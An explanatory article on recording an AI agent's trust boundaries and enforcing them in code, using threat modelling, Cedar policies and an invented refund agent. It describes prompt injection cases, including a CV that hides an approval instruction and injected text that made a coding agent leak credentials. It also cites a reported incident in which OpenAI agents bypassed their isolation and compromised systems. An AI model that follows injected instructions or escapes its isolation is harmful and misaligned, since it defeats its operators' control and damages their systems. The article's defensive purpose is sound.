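# Documenting an AI agent's trust boundaries and checking that the code enforces them

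## Trust boundaries in an agent and the places they can be written down

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions that software then carries out. The model itself only writes text. The ordinary code around it, called the agent runtime, runs tools, which are functions the agent can call, such as a database query or a payment. The runtime builds a prompt, sends it to the model, reads the reply, checks permissions, runs the requested tools and returns the results to the model. It repeats this cycle until the task ends.

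Agents read material that nobody has vouched for, such as web pages, emails and files from strangers, and then act with the permissions they have been given. Each permission allows one form of access, such as reading a file or changing it. Designers therefore have to decide what may influence the agent and what the agent may do. Those decisions apply at trust boundaries, the points where data or commands pass between parts of a system that its designers trust to different degrees. A designer documents each boundary in a boundary record, which lists what crosses, what the rule allows and which code is meant to enforce it. Confirming that the code does enforce the rule requires inspecting the code itself.

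Often there is no record to compare the code with. Joshi (2026) built one runtime and tested ten others by hand, and reports in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* that developers make most such decisions in code and rarely write them down. Joshi then wrote 30 of them down as a checklist and applied it to the home-built runtime. Although Joshi knew that code best, 14 items failed, 11 held and 5 went untested. These results don't give a failure rate for agents in general, because one builder graded one program with no second rater, and the list covers crash recovery and screen display as well as permissions.

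### Why the model's output is only a request

Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts language models with databases. When a developer uses parameterised queries, the database engine receives the command and the user's input separately and never interprets the input as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a web page as one stream of tokens and predicts the next token.

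Prompt injection exploits this by placing text that the model treats as an instruction in material the agent reads. In David C's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. Developers can mark the untrusted passages, train the model to give them less weight, or scan them for suspicious phrases. David C expects such measures to lower the risk but thinks there is a good chance that none will ever remove it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, UC San Diego and five other organisations, contains the stronger conjecture that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. Nobody has proved this, but a designer who gives an agent permission to make payments has reason to plan for it anyway.

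The usual design treats the model's reply as "a request, not a decision", in Joshi's words, and something outside the model decides whether to act on it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, call the model an untrusted code generator whose output must be validated before anything executes it. This precaution matters even without an outside attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents, running in internal evaluations with reduced safeguards, bypassed their isolation and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

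There is some disagreement about whether the model belongs in what security engineers call the trusted computing base, the set of components that must work correctly for the whole system to be secure. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* leaves the model out. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include the model's weights and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), but still distrust what the model produces. Their choice could mislead someone deciding where to write a rule, because it suggests that a rule in the system prompt will be enforced. Leaving the model out seems safer, especially since Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves tell operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

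### What a check has to satisfy

The idea of putting a separate check between an untrusted requester and a protected resource is more than fifty years old. Anderson (1972) wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The threat was a legitimate user who could run their own programs. Anderson proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. The list is like a table with users and programs as rows, resources as columns, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

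Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

- It must be tamper-proof.
- The system must always invoke it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

He then applied them to a Honeywell operating system of the day. The memory checks were not always in force, because most of the system ran in a mode that suspended them. The system had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to verify, and testers had repeatedly broken into it.

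A language model would make a poor reference monitor by the same standard, because anyone who can give it text may be able to change its behaviour, and nobody knows how to analyse one completely. The check belongs in the runtime or further out, at an enforcement point, the place in the code that allows or refuses a request. It also needs to happen before the action, since a monitor that only raises an alarm would come too late to stop a payment. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a defence for coding agents, intercepts each request a tool makes to the operating system and evaluates it before the system acts, so a denied operation never takes effect.

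Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) turned "always invoked" into a design principle called complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The principle covers start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running. Two consequences they drew from it are awkward for agents.

Saltzer and Schroeder advised scepticism towards any scheme that saves time by storing the result of a permission check, because the authority may change in the meantime. *AgentBouncer* first applies a fixed profile, then passes requests that the profile does not cover to a second language model and keeps that model's decisions for the rest of the run. It can also extend a permission from one resource to everything beneath a parent resource. The gain in speed may justify this, but a boundary record ought to mention it.

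The system also needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. When an agent asks for a refund, the source might be the customer, or a sentence that somebody else planted in a document the customer forwarded. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) points out that authorisation in current agent systems verifies that the requester has permission to act, but does not distinguish an authenticated user's command from one embedded in content.

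Saltzer and Schroeder's list also includes least privilege, the rule that a component gets only the permissions its task needs. This limits the damage when something goes wrong. They also point out that if someone misuses a permission, fewer programs could have been responsible, so reviewers have less to audit.

### An invented support agent

The following agent is invented. An online shop uses it to answer support tickets. It reads a customer's ticket, looks up orders and issues refunds, and its designers have set two rules:

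- The agent may read only the orders of the customer who opened the ticket.
- The agent may refund at most $50 per ticket without human approval.

The system has four trust boundaries.

*Ticket text to model.* Anyone with an account can write a ticket, and no code at this boundary can guarantee how the model will interpret it. The designers can still document that a ticket may affect which order the agent looks up and how the agent replies, but must not expand the agent's permissions. Code at the later boundaries has to enforce that limit.

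At the boundary between model output and tool calls, the runtime reads the model's reply, finds a request to call the refund tool with an order number and an amount, and decides whether to run it. The runtime can enforce the $50 limit per ticket here. A check that looks at one call at a time would pass two $30 refunds on the same ticket, so the runtime has to keep a running total. It also needs a rule for failed calls, which whoever writes the code will have to choose if the design doesn't specify one. In *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing such authorisation rules, an attempt that the monitor has admitted uses up quota even when its outcome is unknown. Under that rule, a $50 refund that times out would use up the ticket's allowance.

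*Tool to order database.* If the model filled in the lookup tool's customer number, it could request any customer's orders, and the tool could not tell which requests to reject. The runtime should take the number from the ticket's own record instead. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) similarly says that the platform must attach an agent's identity to each call, outside the arguments that the agent controls. Least privilege also requires database credentials that can only read orders, and only that customer's orders if the database supports it.

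At the boundary between the refund tool and the payment service, the service accepts any refund that arrives with the shop's key. It doesn't check for a ticket or enforce the $50 limit. If a second tool, such as a script for bulk refunds, holds the same key and the agent can call it, the agent can bypass the refund tool's limit. This is a failure of complete mediation, and a reviewer who read only the refund tool's code would miss it.

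Designers may draw these boundaries differently. Joshi lists six, all for material entering the runtime: model output, tool and web content, project files, extensions, text from other agents, and anything that starts work when nobody is present. The shop's database and payment service would not be on this list because they are on the outgoing side. It is worth documenting the boundaries for both what enters the runtime and what leaves it.

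Even if both rules hold, the agent could still give $40 to a customer who does not deserve it. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* makes this point about least privilege in general, which restricts what an agent can do but does not verify that an action suits the task. The $50 rule limits how much the shop can lose per ticket.

### Four places to write the rule

The shop can write its refund limit in any of four places, or in several at once.

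| Place | The refund rule as it might appear there | Can it refuse a refund? |
|---|---|---|
| Design document | A boundary record with the limit, the reason for it and the name of the approver | No |
| The model's instructions | "Never refund more than $50 on a ticket without approval" | No |
| Metadata declared by a tool or skill | A label marking the refund tool as one that changes things | No, unless the runtime has code that acts on it |
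| Policy or program code | A test of the ticket's running total before each refund | Yes, for every request that passes through it |

A design document can record what the other places usually leave out, such as why the limit is $50 and who approves amounts above it, but it has no effect on a running program.

Instructions to the model are harder to classify because they often seem to work. A model told about the limit may well decline to request a larger refund, but if it does make the request, the instruction cannot stop it. *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, from the cloud provider AWS, warns that prompt injection can override such instructions and that a model has no reliable mechanism to enforce an access boundary. Specialists from AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training body, give companies the same advice in guidance covered by Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's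 system prompt is not a security control*. They would limit the database query to the user's own permissions and filter the results before the model sees them. How often models follow such instructions under pressure is a separate, empirical question.

Declared metadata can also describe a trust boundary, but it doesn't enforce one. Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, an open standard through which servers offer tools, each with a text description that the model reads. A tool can also carry labels that mark it as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or in contact with the outside world. In a Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post, the standard's maintainers call all four labels hints and write that "They aren't enforcement." A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. The labels are also yes-or-no, so they can't express a limit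 of $50 per ticket. A runtime can use them, for instance by asking a person to confirm any call labeled destructive, but then the runtime's code enforces the boundary.

A skill is a folder of written instructions and optional scripts that an agent loads and follows. Joshi notes that files of this kind can name programs to run or allow tools. If the runtime honours these entries, they can loosen a trust boundary even though they cannot enforce one. Joshi's rule is that an extension gets no permissions until the user decides to trust it.

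The last place is code, including policy as code, which means access rules in a formal language that a program evaluates on each request. Code is the only place where the shop can stop a refund, though it can also enforce the wrong rule. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a coding agent that asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but ran one network diagnostic command without asking. Injected text got the agent to leak credentials through that command. The check worked as written, but its developers had overlooked this case. The paper acknowledges that enforcing a policy does not establish that the policy captures what people intended.

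The design document is easier to read and discuss, but only the enforced policy can block an action, and that policy may not match what people intended. Engineers disagree about which description should be authoritative. Some choose the design document, because it lets reviewers see all the boundaries together, often on a data flow diagram, and judge whether the rules are right. Others choose the enforced policy alone, because any separate description can go out of date without anyone noticing. A third group chooses a design model that engineers keep checking against the code, an approach that goes back to Anderson's demand for a demonstration that the finished system conforms to its model.

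## The case for recording boundaries in the design document

Suppose a reviewer of the support agent's code finds a bulk refund script that never checks the $50 limit. The reviewer can't tell from the code whether a developer forgot the check or the shop's managers wanted an unlimited tool for product recalls. People who want trust boundaries recorded in the design document argue from cases like this that nobody can notice a missing check until someone has written that it should exist.

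Microsoft's security engineers made a version of this argument in the 2000s. *Threat Modeling*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, suggests that the biggest problem in designing secure software may be a lack of criteria for success, since a team needs some idea of what success looks like to avoid failures. *Publish Your Threat Models!* (Kohnfelder and Shostack, 2025) extends the argument to outsiders who have to judge a finished product. A threat model is a structured account of what could go wrong in a system and what its makers do about it. Kohnfelder and Shostack think that deriving a complete one from source code is a major undertaking, if it is possible, because developers leave some choices unrecorded and the code doesn't include operating procedures.

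Taken literally, the claim is too strong. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, ran their own scanning tool on a typical agent and got four warnings about data passing between components without validation. Nobody had written a design document for the tool to consult, but it had a built-in general rule that some code should validate data at every trust boundary. No tool can have a built-in rule about a $50 limit, which exists only because this shop chose it. The case for writing boundaries down is therefore strongest for rules specific to one product.

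### From a drawing to a list of threats

The method began with *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), which gave Microsoft's product teams six categories of threat to look for during design: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (STRIDE). *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) describes the process that developed around these categories, which Shostack was then running there. Engineers draw the system, list the threats, choose a response to each and check the result.

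The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by 15 practitioners, covers similar points in four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good enough job. The practitioners put conversation before documents, which in their view record a common understanding that people have already reached by talking.

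The drawing is usually a data flow diagram. Circles stand for processes, pairs of parallel lines for data stores, rectangles for outside parties and arrows for the data moving between them. Threat modellers add a dotted line for each trust boundary. In the support agent's diagram, the customer and the payment service are outside parties. The runtime, the model and the two tools are processes, and the order database is a data store. The runtime also has to store each ticket's running refund total, so the diagram needs a second data store, which does not appear in the shop's two rules.

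Hernan and colleagues' rules of thumb for spotting a bad drawing include that every data store needs someone who writes to it and someone who reads from it. In their first drawing of an invented system that collects sales figures, nobody read from the database, because the customer had never mentioned reading the data. They also redrew the sales staff's computers as outside parties, since an attacker using one of those computers would not have to use the company's software.

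They call trust boundaries perhaps the most subjective part of the diagram. In 2008, Shostack defined a boundary as a place where the two sides operate at different privilege levels. That definition suits the line between the refund tool and the payment service, but a customer's ticket is only text and has no privilege level. He has since dropped the word "trust" from the term because some learners got stuck on its meaning, as he explains in *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries* on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He notes that engineers use "boundary" for a place, for the policy that should hold there, and for the technical system that enforces it. A written record should keep these three meanings separate, because a team can have the place and the policy without the enforcing system.

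Once the team has marked the boundaries, it goes through the six STRIDE threat categories. In Hernan and colleagues' scheme, data flows and data stores are open to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. Outside parties are open to spoofing and repudiation, and processes are open to all six threats. A boundary crossing usually involves a data flow, a process and something on the other side, so it makes sense to check each crossing for all six. The table applies the six categories to the point where the support agent's runtime receives a refund request from the model.

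| Category | Property at risk | Example at the refund request |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Knowing who is acting | Someone opens the ticket from a customer's stolen account |
| Tampering | Data changes only in proper ways | Another program resets the ticket's running total |
| Repudiation | Nobody can deny what they did | The log shows the refund but not who approved it |
| Information disclosure | Only the right people see data | A refusal message reveals that another customer's order exists |
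| Denial of service | The system works when people need it | A flood of tickets fills the queue for human approval |
| Elevation of privilege | Users do only what the rules allow | Text in a ticket leads to a $200 refund without approval |

Working through the categories can expose a missing check before any code exists. While considering how someone might tamper with the list of sales staff, Hernan and colleagues noticed that the design had no way to identify sales staff. A prepared list of questions about tampering then led them to ask what would happen if a salesperson submitted the same figures twice. The support agent needs an answer to the same question, because if a refund times out and the runtime retries it, the customer may receive the money twice.

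Shostack lists four responses to a threat, in order of preference: redesign the system, use a standard protection, cautiously build a special one, or accept the risk under the company's policy. The shop might use all four. It could redesign the bulk-refund script so that the agent cannot call it, and give the lookup tool a standard read-only database account. The running total is a special protection the shop's developers have to write themselves. The shop could also accept that the agent will sometimes refund $40 to a customer who does not deserve it. An accepted risk does not show in the code, so unless someone writes it down, a later reviewer will probably take it for an oversight.

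Microsoft's teams then entered threats as bugs and protections as features, because developers already knew how to track both. Named individuals had to sign off that each threat model included every trust boundary and accurately described what the team was building.

Most of the evidence that this works comes from the people who ran it. Hernan and colleagues report that in nearly every case the method turned up a design issue that might otherwise have gone unnoticed until much later, but they had no comparison group. When a reviewer asked Shostack for evidence that Microsoft's approaches were the right ones, he answered that he claimed only that they were useful. Experiments with reviewers would be needed to separate the effect of the written boundaries from the effect of several engineers spending an afternoon thinking about security.

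### What an agent adds to the drawing

Threat modelling developed around software with known code paths and fairly predictable outputs. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* acknowledges that agents break many of those assumptions. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, lists memory, tool authorisation and delegation between agents as design choices that can limit the risk or make it worse.

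In the conference talk *Every Component Passed Review*, security architect Schneider divides an agent into five zones: inputs, planning, tool execution, memory and messages between agents. Reviewers can find the trust boundaries by looking for every hand-off from one zone to another. He says a diagram that shows none of these boundaries is only an optimistic component diagram.

The diagram should show the model, which is in the planning zone, as a process with untrusted output. Data flows both to and from tools, and the diagram should mark what they return as untrusted too. When the support agent looks up an order, for example, the result may include a delivery note that a customer typed. Tool descriptions are also untrusted input if someone outside the shop wrote them.

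If the shop later lets its agent keep summaries of old tickets in memory, a sentence from one customer's ticket on Tuesday could influence the agent's reply to a different customer on Friday, although neither ticket looks unusual by itself. Schneider would have the reviewer ask whether each stored item is labeled with its origin, and whether tool output can enter memory without a check. For systems with several agents, he asks whether an agent that reads messages from strangers can give direct instructions to an agent that moves money.

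The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, has a framework for agents called MAESTRO, which divides a system into seven layers, from the model at the bottom to outside users and services at the top. *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, which credits a guide from the security project OWASP, turns the framework into a ten-phase process. In the boundary phase, analysts group components into zones by trust level, list every crossing between zones, and check each crossing for authentication, authorisation, input validation, output encoding, encryption, rate limits and logging.

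Analysts also trace whose identity the agent uses when it crosses each boundary. A support agent whose database account can read every order is a confused deputy, the security term for a program that can be led to use its own authority on behalf of someone who has less.

Engineers disagree about how much of traditional threat modelling still applies to AI agents. Leath and Huang argue that an agent's trust boundaries are dynamic because the model's behaviour at run time defines them. In *PHANTOM-B*, Shostack (2026) thinks ordinary data flow diagrams can show language models and MCP servers without extension. He applies STRIDE to the whole system and adds eight prompts for analysing the parts that call a language model. These cover problems such as prompt injection, over-reliance on the model's output and missing security engineering.

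For the support agent, Shostack seems closer to the truth. The model chooses which tool to request, but the shop fixed the list of tools before the ticket arrived, and that list determines which boundaries exist. If an agent can install tools or load skills while it runs, Leath and Huang's description fits better, and the design needs another boundary where new tools enter.

Shostack also rates MAESTRO as very hard to learn, partly because it does not follow the four questions. He was promoting his own alternative and did not evaluate the threats MAESTRO covers, so his rating is weak evidence against its content. But his complaint about effort is consistent with his experience at Microsoft, where earlier methods had grown to nine or even eleven steps, some of which probably only a specialist could do.

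### The fields of a boundary record

*A Guide to Threat Modelling for Developers* points out that there is no agreed standard for a threat model, so a team has to choose the fields of its boundary records. The fields used here come mostly from the practices above. Engineers use "boundary" to mean the place, the policy or the enforcing system.

The idea for a field recording what the receiver may trust comes from Shostack's 2008 paper, where he observes that data can be trusted only for certain purposes even after it passes a check. For example, a program may confirm that a message is a valid email without establishing whether its contents are true.

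The link to code comes from the eighth phase of *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, in which analysts read the source and mark each protection as implemented, partially implemented or not implemented, citing the file, function and line numbers as evidence. Without access to the source, they must treat every protection as only planned unless the vendor supplies other evidence. Line numbers change when someone edits the code above them, so a function name is a more durable reference. The analysts also look for tests, on the principle that untested controls are unreliable.

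Here are two complete records for the support agent, with invented file names and versions.

| Field | Model output to refund tool | Lookup tool to order database |
|---|---|---|
| What crosses, and in which direction | In: an order number and an amount. Back: a confirmation or a refusal | Out: an order number and a customer number. Back: the order's details |
| What the receiver may trust | Nothing from the model beyond the fact that it made a request. The runtime supplies the ticket number | The customer number, because the runtime copies it from the ticket's own record. Order details are information, never instructions |
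| Permission | Refunds of up to $50 in total per ticket; above that, only with a support manager's approval | Read the orders of the customer who opened the ticket; change nothing |
| Enforcement point | `authorise_refund()` in `refunds.py` | `find_order()` in `orders.py`, plus a read-only database account |
| When the check fails | Refuse, log the attempt and send the ticket to a manager. Refuse also if the running total is unavailable. A refund that times out counts towards the total | Answer "order not found", whether the order belongs to someone else or does not exist. Log the attempt |
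| Test | Two $30 refunds on one ticket, first in turn and then at the same moment; only one may succeed | A request for another customer's order, and an attempt to change an order; both must fail |
| Owner | Payments team | Orders team |
| Code version at last check | `4f2a9c1`, 14 September 2026 | `b07de35`, 2 September 2026 |

To fill in the failure field, the team has to decide what happens when the running total is unavailable. Otherwise, a developer under pressure might well have let the refund through. The test with simultaneous requests covers another case that is easy to miss. If the runtime reads the total for both requests before it updates the total for either, it checks each refund without counting the other.

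Neither record mentions the bulk-refund script, because the script never calls `authorise_refund()`. It would appear in the record for the next boundary, between the shop's programs and the payment service, if that record lists every program that holds the payment key. A team that documented only its existing checks would have no such record.

Recording each crossing separately can still miss harm that builds up over several. Schneider describes systems in which every component passed its own review but the agent still leaked data through a series of permitted steps. Hernan and colleagues concede that their own method has a related limit, since nobody can yet show that components that each resist a threat will still resist it when combined. The shop could add a few complete paths to its document, such as the one from a ticket through the model and the order database to the reply to the customer,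 and work out the most harm a ticket could do along each.

### Published threat models and the law

Kohnfelder and Shostack want companies to publish their threat models. A customer who can read one can decide which protections to add and which would only duplicate what the product already does. They answer the worry that publication could help attackers partly by citing Saltzer and Schroeder's old principle of open design, under which a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. A company might still remove owners' names and file paths before publication, and the paper gives advice on such redactions.

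Google has come close to doing this. The Shostack + Friends Blog's *Google's approach to AI Agents* treats a 17-page Google white paper on agent security as a threat model, though it isn't labelled as one, with rogue actions and disclosure of sensitive data as its two main concerns. Shostack's main practical complaint, which an owner field would have resolved, is that Google should be clearer about which checks are its responsibility and which are its customers'.

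Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* is closer to the method described here. Developers wrap their agents in the toolkit, which checks actions against a policy before they happen. Microsoft names four trust boundaries: human to agent, agent to agent, agent to tool, and agent to the platform's control systems, such as package registries and release pipelines. A table gives an example risk and the main protections for each STRIDE category.

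The most useful part is a list of configurations in which the toolkit runs but protects nothing. If nobody loads a policy, the toolkit allows every action by default. A developer can also import the toolkit, never configure it, and believe that the agent is under control. Microsoft credits an outside security team, Periculo, with finding these problems. A reviewer who relied only on the policy files would have trouble seeing either one, because there may be no policy file in either case.

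However, the document lacks details that someone checking the code would need, as it gives no file, function, test, owner or code version for any of the four boundaries. It is also hard to follow how the toolkit handles data travelling from tool to agent. Microsoft lists the cleaning of prompts and context among the protections, but says under remaining risks that the toolkit does not govern the documents and other knowledge that agents consume. A separate record for data returning from tools would show how far the cleaning goes. The document would help a company decide whether to adopt the toolkit, but the company would still have to write its own boundary records. Microsoft seems to accept this, since it also lists gaps between the documented controls and a customer's actual deployment as a remaining risk.

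Some of this documentation is becoming a legal requirement. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers many technology products, and Article 13(4), as Kohnfelder and Shostack quote it, requires a cybersecurity risk assessment in the product's technical documentation. They give late 2027 as the effective date. They consider a threat model an essential part of any such assessment and conclude that the Act practically requires companies to publish one. But the passage they quote only covers what the technical documentation must contain, and it doesn't mention publication, individual boundaries or links to code. Australian guidance for buyers of industrial control technology is more specific and calls for a "full and detailed threat model" as a condition of purchase.

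### Stating what is not a boundary

A design document can also list protections that the system does not offer. Kohnfelder and Garg asked Microsoft's teams from the start to identify the threats their products did not address and to give clear reasons. As an example, they wrote that nothing on Windows 95 and its close relatives protected one user's data from another user of the same machine, and that this was a fundamental limitation of the platform. They also admitted that Microsoft could do very little about a malicious administrator.

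Such statements are especially useful when vulnerability reports arrive. A typical report shows that someone can make the system do something surprising, and the team must decide whether that breaks a promise. If the document lists both boundaries and non-boundaries, the team can start by looking the case up. Kohnfelder and Shostack even count the rules of a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, as a form of threat model, because the rules specify which threats are in scope.

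Suppose the shop receives three reports about its support agent. The first shows a $200 refund that nobody approved. This breaks a recorded boundary, so the payments team treats it as urgent. The second shows that a customer can get the agent to answer in rhyme. If the document states that the agent's tone is not a boundary, the team can thank the reporter and close the case. The third shows that a customer can read the internal notes on their own order. The document doesn't mention these notes, so the shop has to decide whether customers may see them, then record the decision so that the next such report is easier to handle.

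Almost every design document for an agent should record that guardrails, the filters that screen what goes into a model or comes out of it, are not security boundaries. Brauchler (2025), a director at the security firm NCC Group, makes this point in his conference talk *When Guardrails Aren't Enough* and describes guardrails as statistical measures. A report that some text got past the filter is therefore a reason to improve the filter, but it is an emergency only if there is no enforcement point behind it. If a shop records that its filter is not a boundary and then cannot name what does limit refunds, it has found a serious gap.

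A company could abuse this by declaring its weakest points to be non-boundaries and closing every report about them. Publishing these declarations offers some protection, because customers can see what the company has declined to promise. Kohnfelder and Shostack suggest that buyers treat the omission of obvious threats as a possible sign of underinvestment, and buyers should probably be equally suspicious of an implausible non-boundary.

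### Keeping the record current

The usual objection is that a design document is out of date almost as soon as someone writes it. Leath and Huang raise this objection even though they favour threat modelling. Different developers add a tool, edit the system prompt or connect a plugin, and each change alters what the agent can do, but nobody updates the document on the company wiki.

Recording the code version doesn't stop the document from going out of date, but it lets a reader see how old the information is. A reviewer who finds version `4f2a9c1` in the refund record can list every change to `refunds.py` since then. If there are none, the description of `authorise_refund()` probably still holds. Otherwise, the reviewer can start by checking those changes.

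The other reply is to update the document in the same code review as the program. *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* has the team keep its threat model in version control alongside the code and repeat the code check whenever someone changes a protection. A developer who wants to raise the refund limit to $75 would then submit the new limit, test and record together, and a colleague would approve or reject all three.

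Both replies work best for changes to code that the record already names. Whoever writes the bulk-refund script bypasses them unintentionally by creating a new file and never touching `refunds.py`, so the refund record still looks current. To catch this, the team needs event-based triggers, such as a new tool or a new program that receives the payment key. The MAESTRO process includes triggers for new agents, tools and integrations, with a review at least every quarter in case someone misses one.

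Leath and Huang automate part of the work with a tool that rebuilds a list of threats from the code each time a developer proposes a change. It shows only the threats that the change introduces or alters, and can block the change if they are serious. They say that developers who see these lists start adding permission checks earlier, but they give no figures and are describing their own product. Because the tool builds its list from the code, the list reflects the code even when the code is wrong. If a developer accidentally changed the limit from $50 to $500, the tool would need the written rule to recognise the error. Shostack, who pointed out that "the model is not the code", was already asking in 2008 for a different kind of tool, one that compares a written design with the code.

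Until such a comparison is routine, people have to do the updating, which may be a lot of work. The shop can manage four boundaries by hand, but Microsoft's diagrams typically had between 10 and 150 elements. Shostack estimated that most of the people working on them had received at most two hours of threat-modelling training in the previous few years. Teams that have a language model draw the diagram may not notice when boundaries are missing. Shostack's *PHANTOM-B* describes a student on one of his courses who judged a model's diagram to be "pretty good", although it had no trust boundaries.

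## The case for stating boundaries only as enforced policy

A boundary record takes work to maintain because it is a second description of what the code already does, and some engineers would rather do without it. If a program evaluates the refund rule itself on every call, the rule can't drift from what the system enforces. Someone who raises the limit from $50 to $75 edits one line, and the new limit applies to the next refund request.

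The AWS and SANS specialists who warned companies against relying on system prompts base their September 2026 guidance, covered by Help Net Security, on this idea. "The model is never the control," they write. They call default-deny at the tool call, which refuses every call that no rule allows, the most critical architectural pattern for securing agents. It works even while injected text is steering the model. Monitoring for unusual behaviour, by contrast, needs at least 30 days of data before anyone tunes the alarms.

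To run such checks at scale, the guidance recommends writing policy as code, using either Cedar, a policy language that AWS developed, or Open Policy Agent, an open-source engine with its own language. AWS has a commercial interest in preferring Cedar because it sells a service built on it, but the argument for default refusal would hold with any engine.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains why the rules should sit outside both the agent and the tools. Checks inside tool code can be robust, but they end up scattered across many tools, which makes them hard to audit. Languages like Python are also too expressive to analyse reliably. With one policy file in a restricted language, a reviewer of the support agent could read a page of rules instead of `refunds.py`, `orders.py` and any files added later.

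Default refusal also helps with new tools, which a design document can easily miss. If a developer puts a bulk-refund tool behind a policy engine, the engine refuses every call to it until somebody writes a rule allowing them. People tend to notice the missing rule because the tool doesn't work.

### From a proposed call to a decision

Suppose the support agent's model asks to refund $40 on a ticket. The check then has four steps:

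1. The runtime, or a gateway in front of the tools, intercepts the call before any tool runs.
2. It builds a request that names who is asking, the action, the resource and the context, which here includes the amount.
3. The policy engine compares the request with the rules. Cedar allows it only if at least one "permit" rule matches and no "forbid" rule does, whatever order the rules are in.
4. The runtime runs the tool or returns a refusal to the model.

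How much a policy check can guarantee depends on where each value in the request comes from. In an example from AWS, a policy for bulk discounts tests the customer's tier and the size of the order. The tier comes from a signed identity token that the model can't alter, but the order size comes from the model's own tool call. The policy engine can reject an order size outside the permitted range, but it can't verify that a size within the range is correct.

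Newer systems track where a tool call's arguments come from. In *AgentCap* (2026), policy authors mark the task instruction and selected application fields as trusted, and free-form text from tools as untrusted. The engine checks the agent, the request and the session before issuing a token, and a gateway verifies the token before forwarding the call. *ActGov* (2026) has a language model classify details such as a parameter's origin, then applies fixed rules to the result. The model doesn't make the final decision, but a wrong classification could still lead the rules to allow a call they should refuse.

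Speed is a weak objection to enforced policy. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a policy engine replayed recorded airline-service requests from 32 concurrent agents, and its median decision took 0.19 milliseconds on the server. A team with an engine that fast has little reason to store old decisions for reuse, a shortcut Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted.

### The refund rule as a policy

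Here is the support agent's limit in Cedar, with amounts in cents:

```
permit (
  principal == Shop::Agent::"support",
  action == Shop::Action::"issueRefund",
  resource is Shop::Ticket
)
when {
  context.amount > 0 &&
  (context.refundedSoFar + context.amount <= 5000 ||
   context.managerApproved)
};
```

The first condition rules out negative refunds, which could otherwise lower the running total and allow further refunds. The rest allows a refund if it keeps the ticket's total at or below $50, or if a manager has approved it.

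A simpler version that tested only `context.amount <= 5000` would allow three separate $40 requests on one ticket, which the full rule would not.

| Request | Limit on each call | Paid so far | Limit on the ticket's total | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $40 | Allow | $40 | Allow | $40 |
| Second $40 | Allow | $80 | Refuse | $40 |
| Third $40 | Allow | $120 | Refuse | $40 |

Cedar can't keep the running total, because its designers left out stateful operations to make policies easier to analyse. The runtime has to keep the total and supply it with each request. If a bug made the runtime always send zero, the policy file would look correct and the engine would evaluate it correctly, but the customer would still get $120. So part of this boundary is in ordinary program code, even for a team that keeps all its rules in Cedar. The refund examples in AWS's article test only the amount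 of a single call, so a shop that copied them would get the weaker, per-call limit.

Alternatively, the monitor can do the counting. *Agenra* attaches a quota to each permission that limits the number of uses, so "one refund of at most $50" fits more naturally than "$50 in total". It also makes each approval valid for one exact call, and only once. The shop's `managerApproved` field needs the same restrictions, or a manager's approval of a $60 refund might carry over to a $600 one.

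Counting how often a permission is used creates problems of its own. Suppose a task may delete file A once and file B once, and the monitor checks the permission for B first. If someone broadens that permission to cover either file, deleting A uses it up and leaves none for B, so a legitimate job fails. The agent can also delete A twice, once under each permission. *Agenra* includes a check for such problems. In a set of 51 changes that its designers wrote, the check certified all 21 harmless ones and none of the 30 that broke an existing workflow. But "harmless" here means only that existing workflows still work. One change that passed the check raised the quota on sending a report, which allowed a second send that the original task forbade.

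### What analysis of a policy can prove

Cedar has no loops or state, so software can translate a policy into logical formulas and check it against every possible request instead of a sample. In AWS's examples, this analysis finds a refund rule that can never apply because it requires a customer to be in the gold and platinum tiers at once. It also finds a discount rule that always applies because it accepts orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100.

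The analysis can also compare two versions of a policy. In one of AWS's examples, adding a condition to the exception in a discount rule makes the policy less strict, although the change looks stricter. The exception now covers fewer orders, so an order for 73 limited-edition items goes from refused to allowed. The comparison would report a mistyped $500 refund limit and a deliberate rise to $75 in the same way, because it has no record of what the shop intended.

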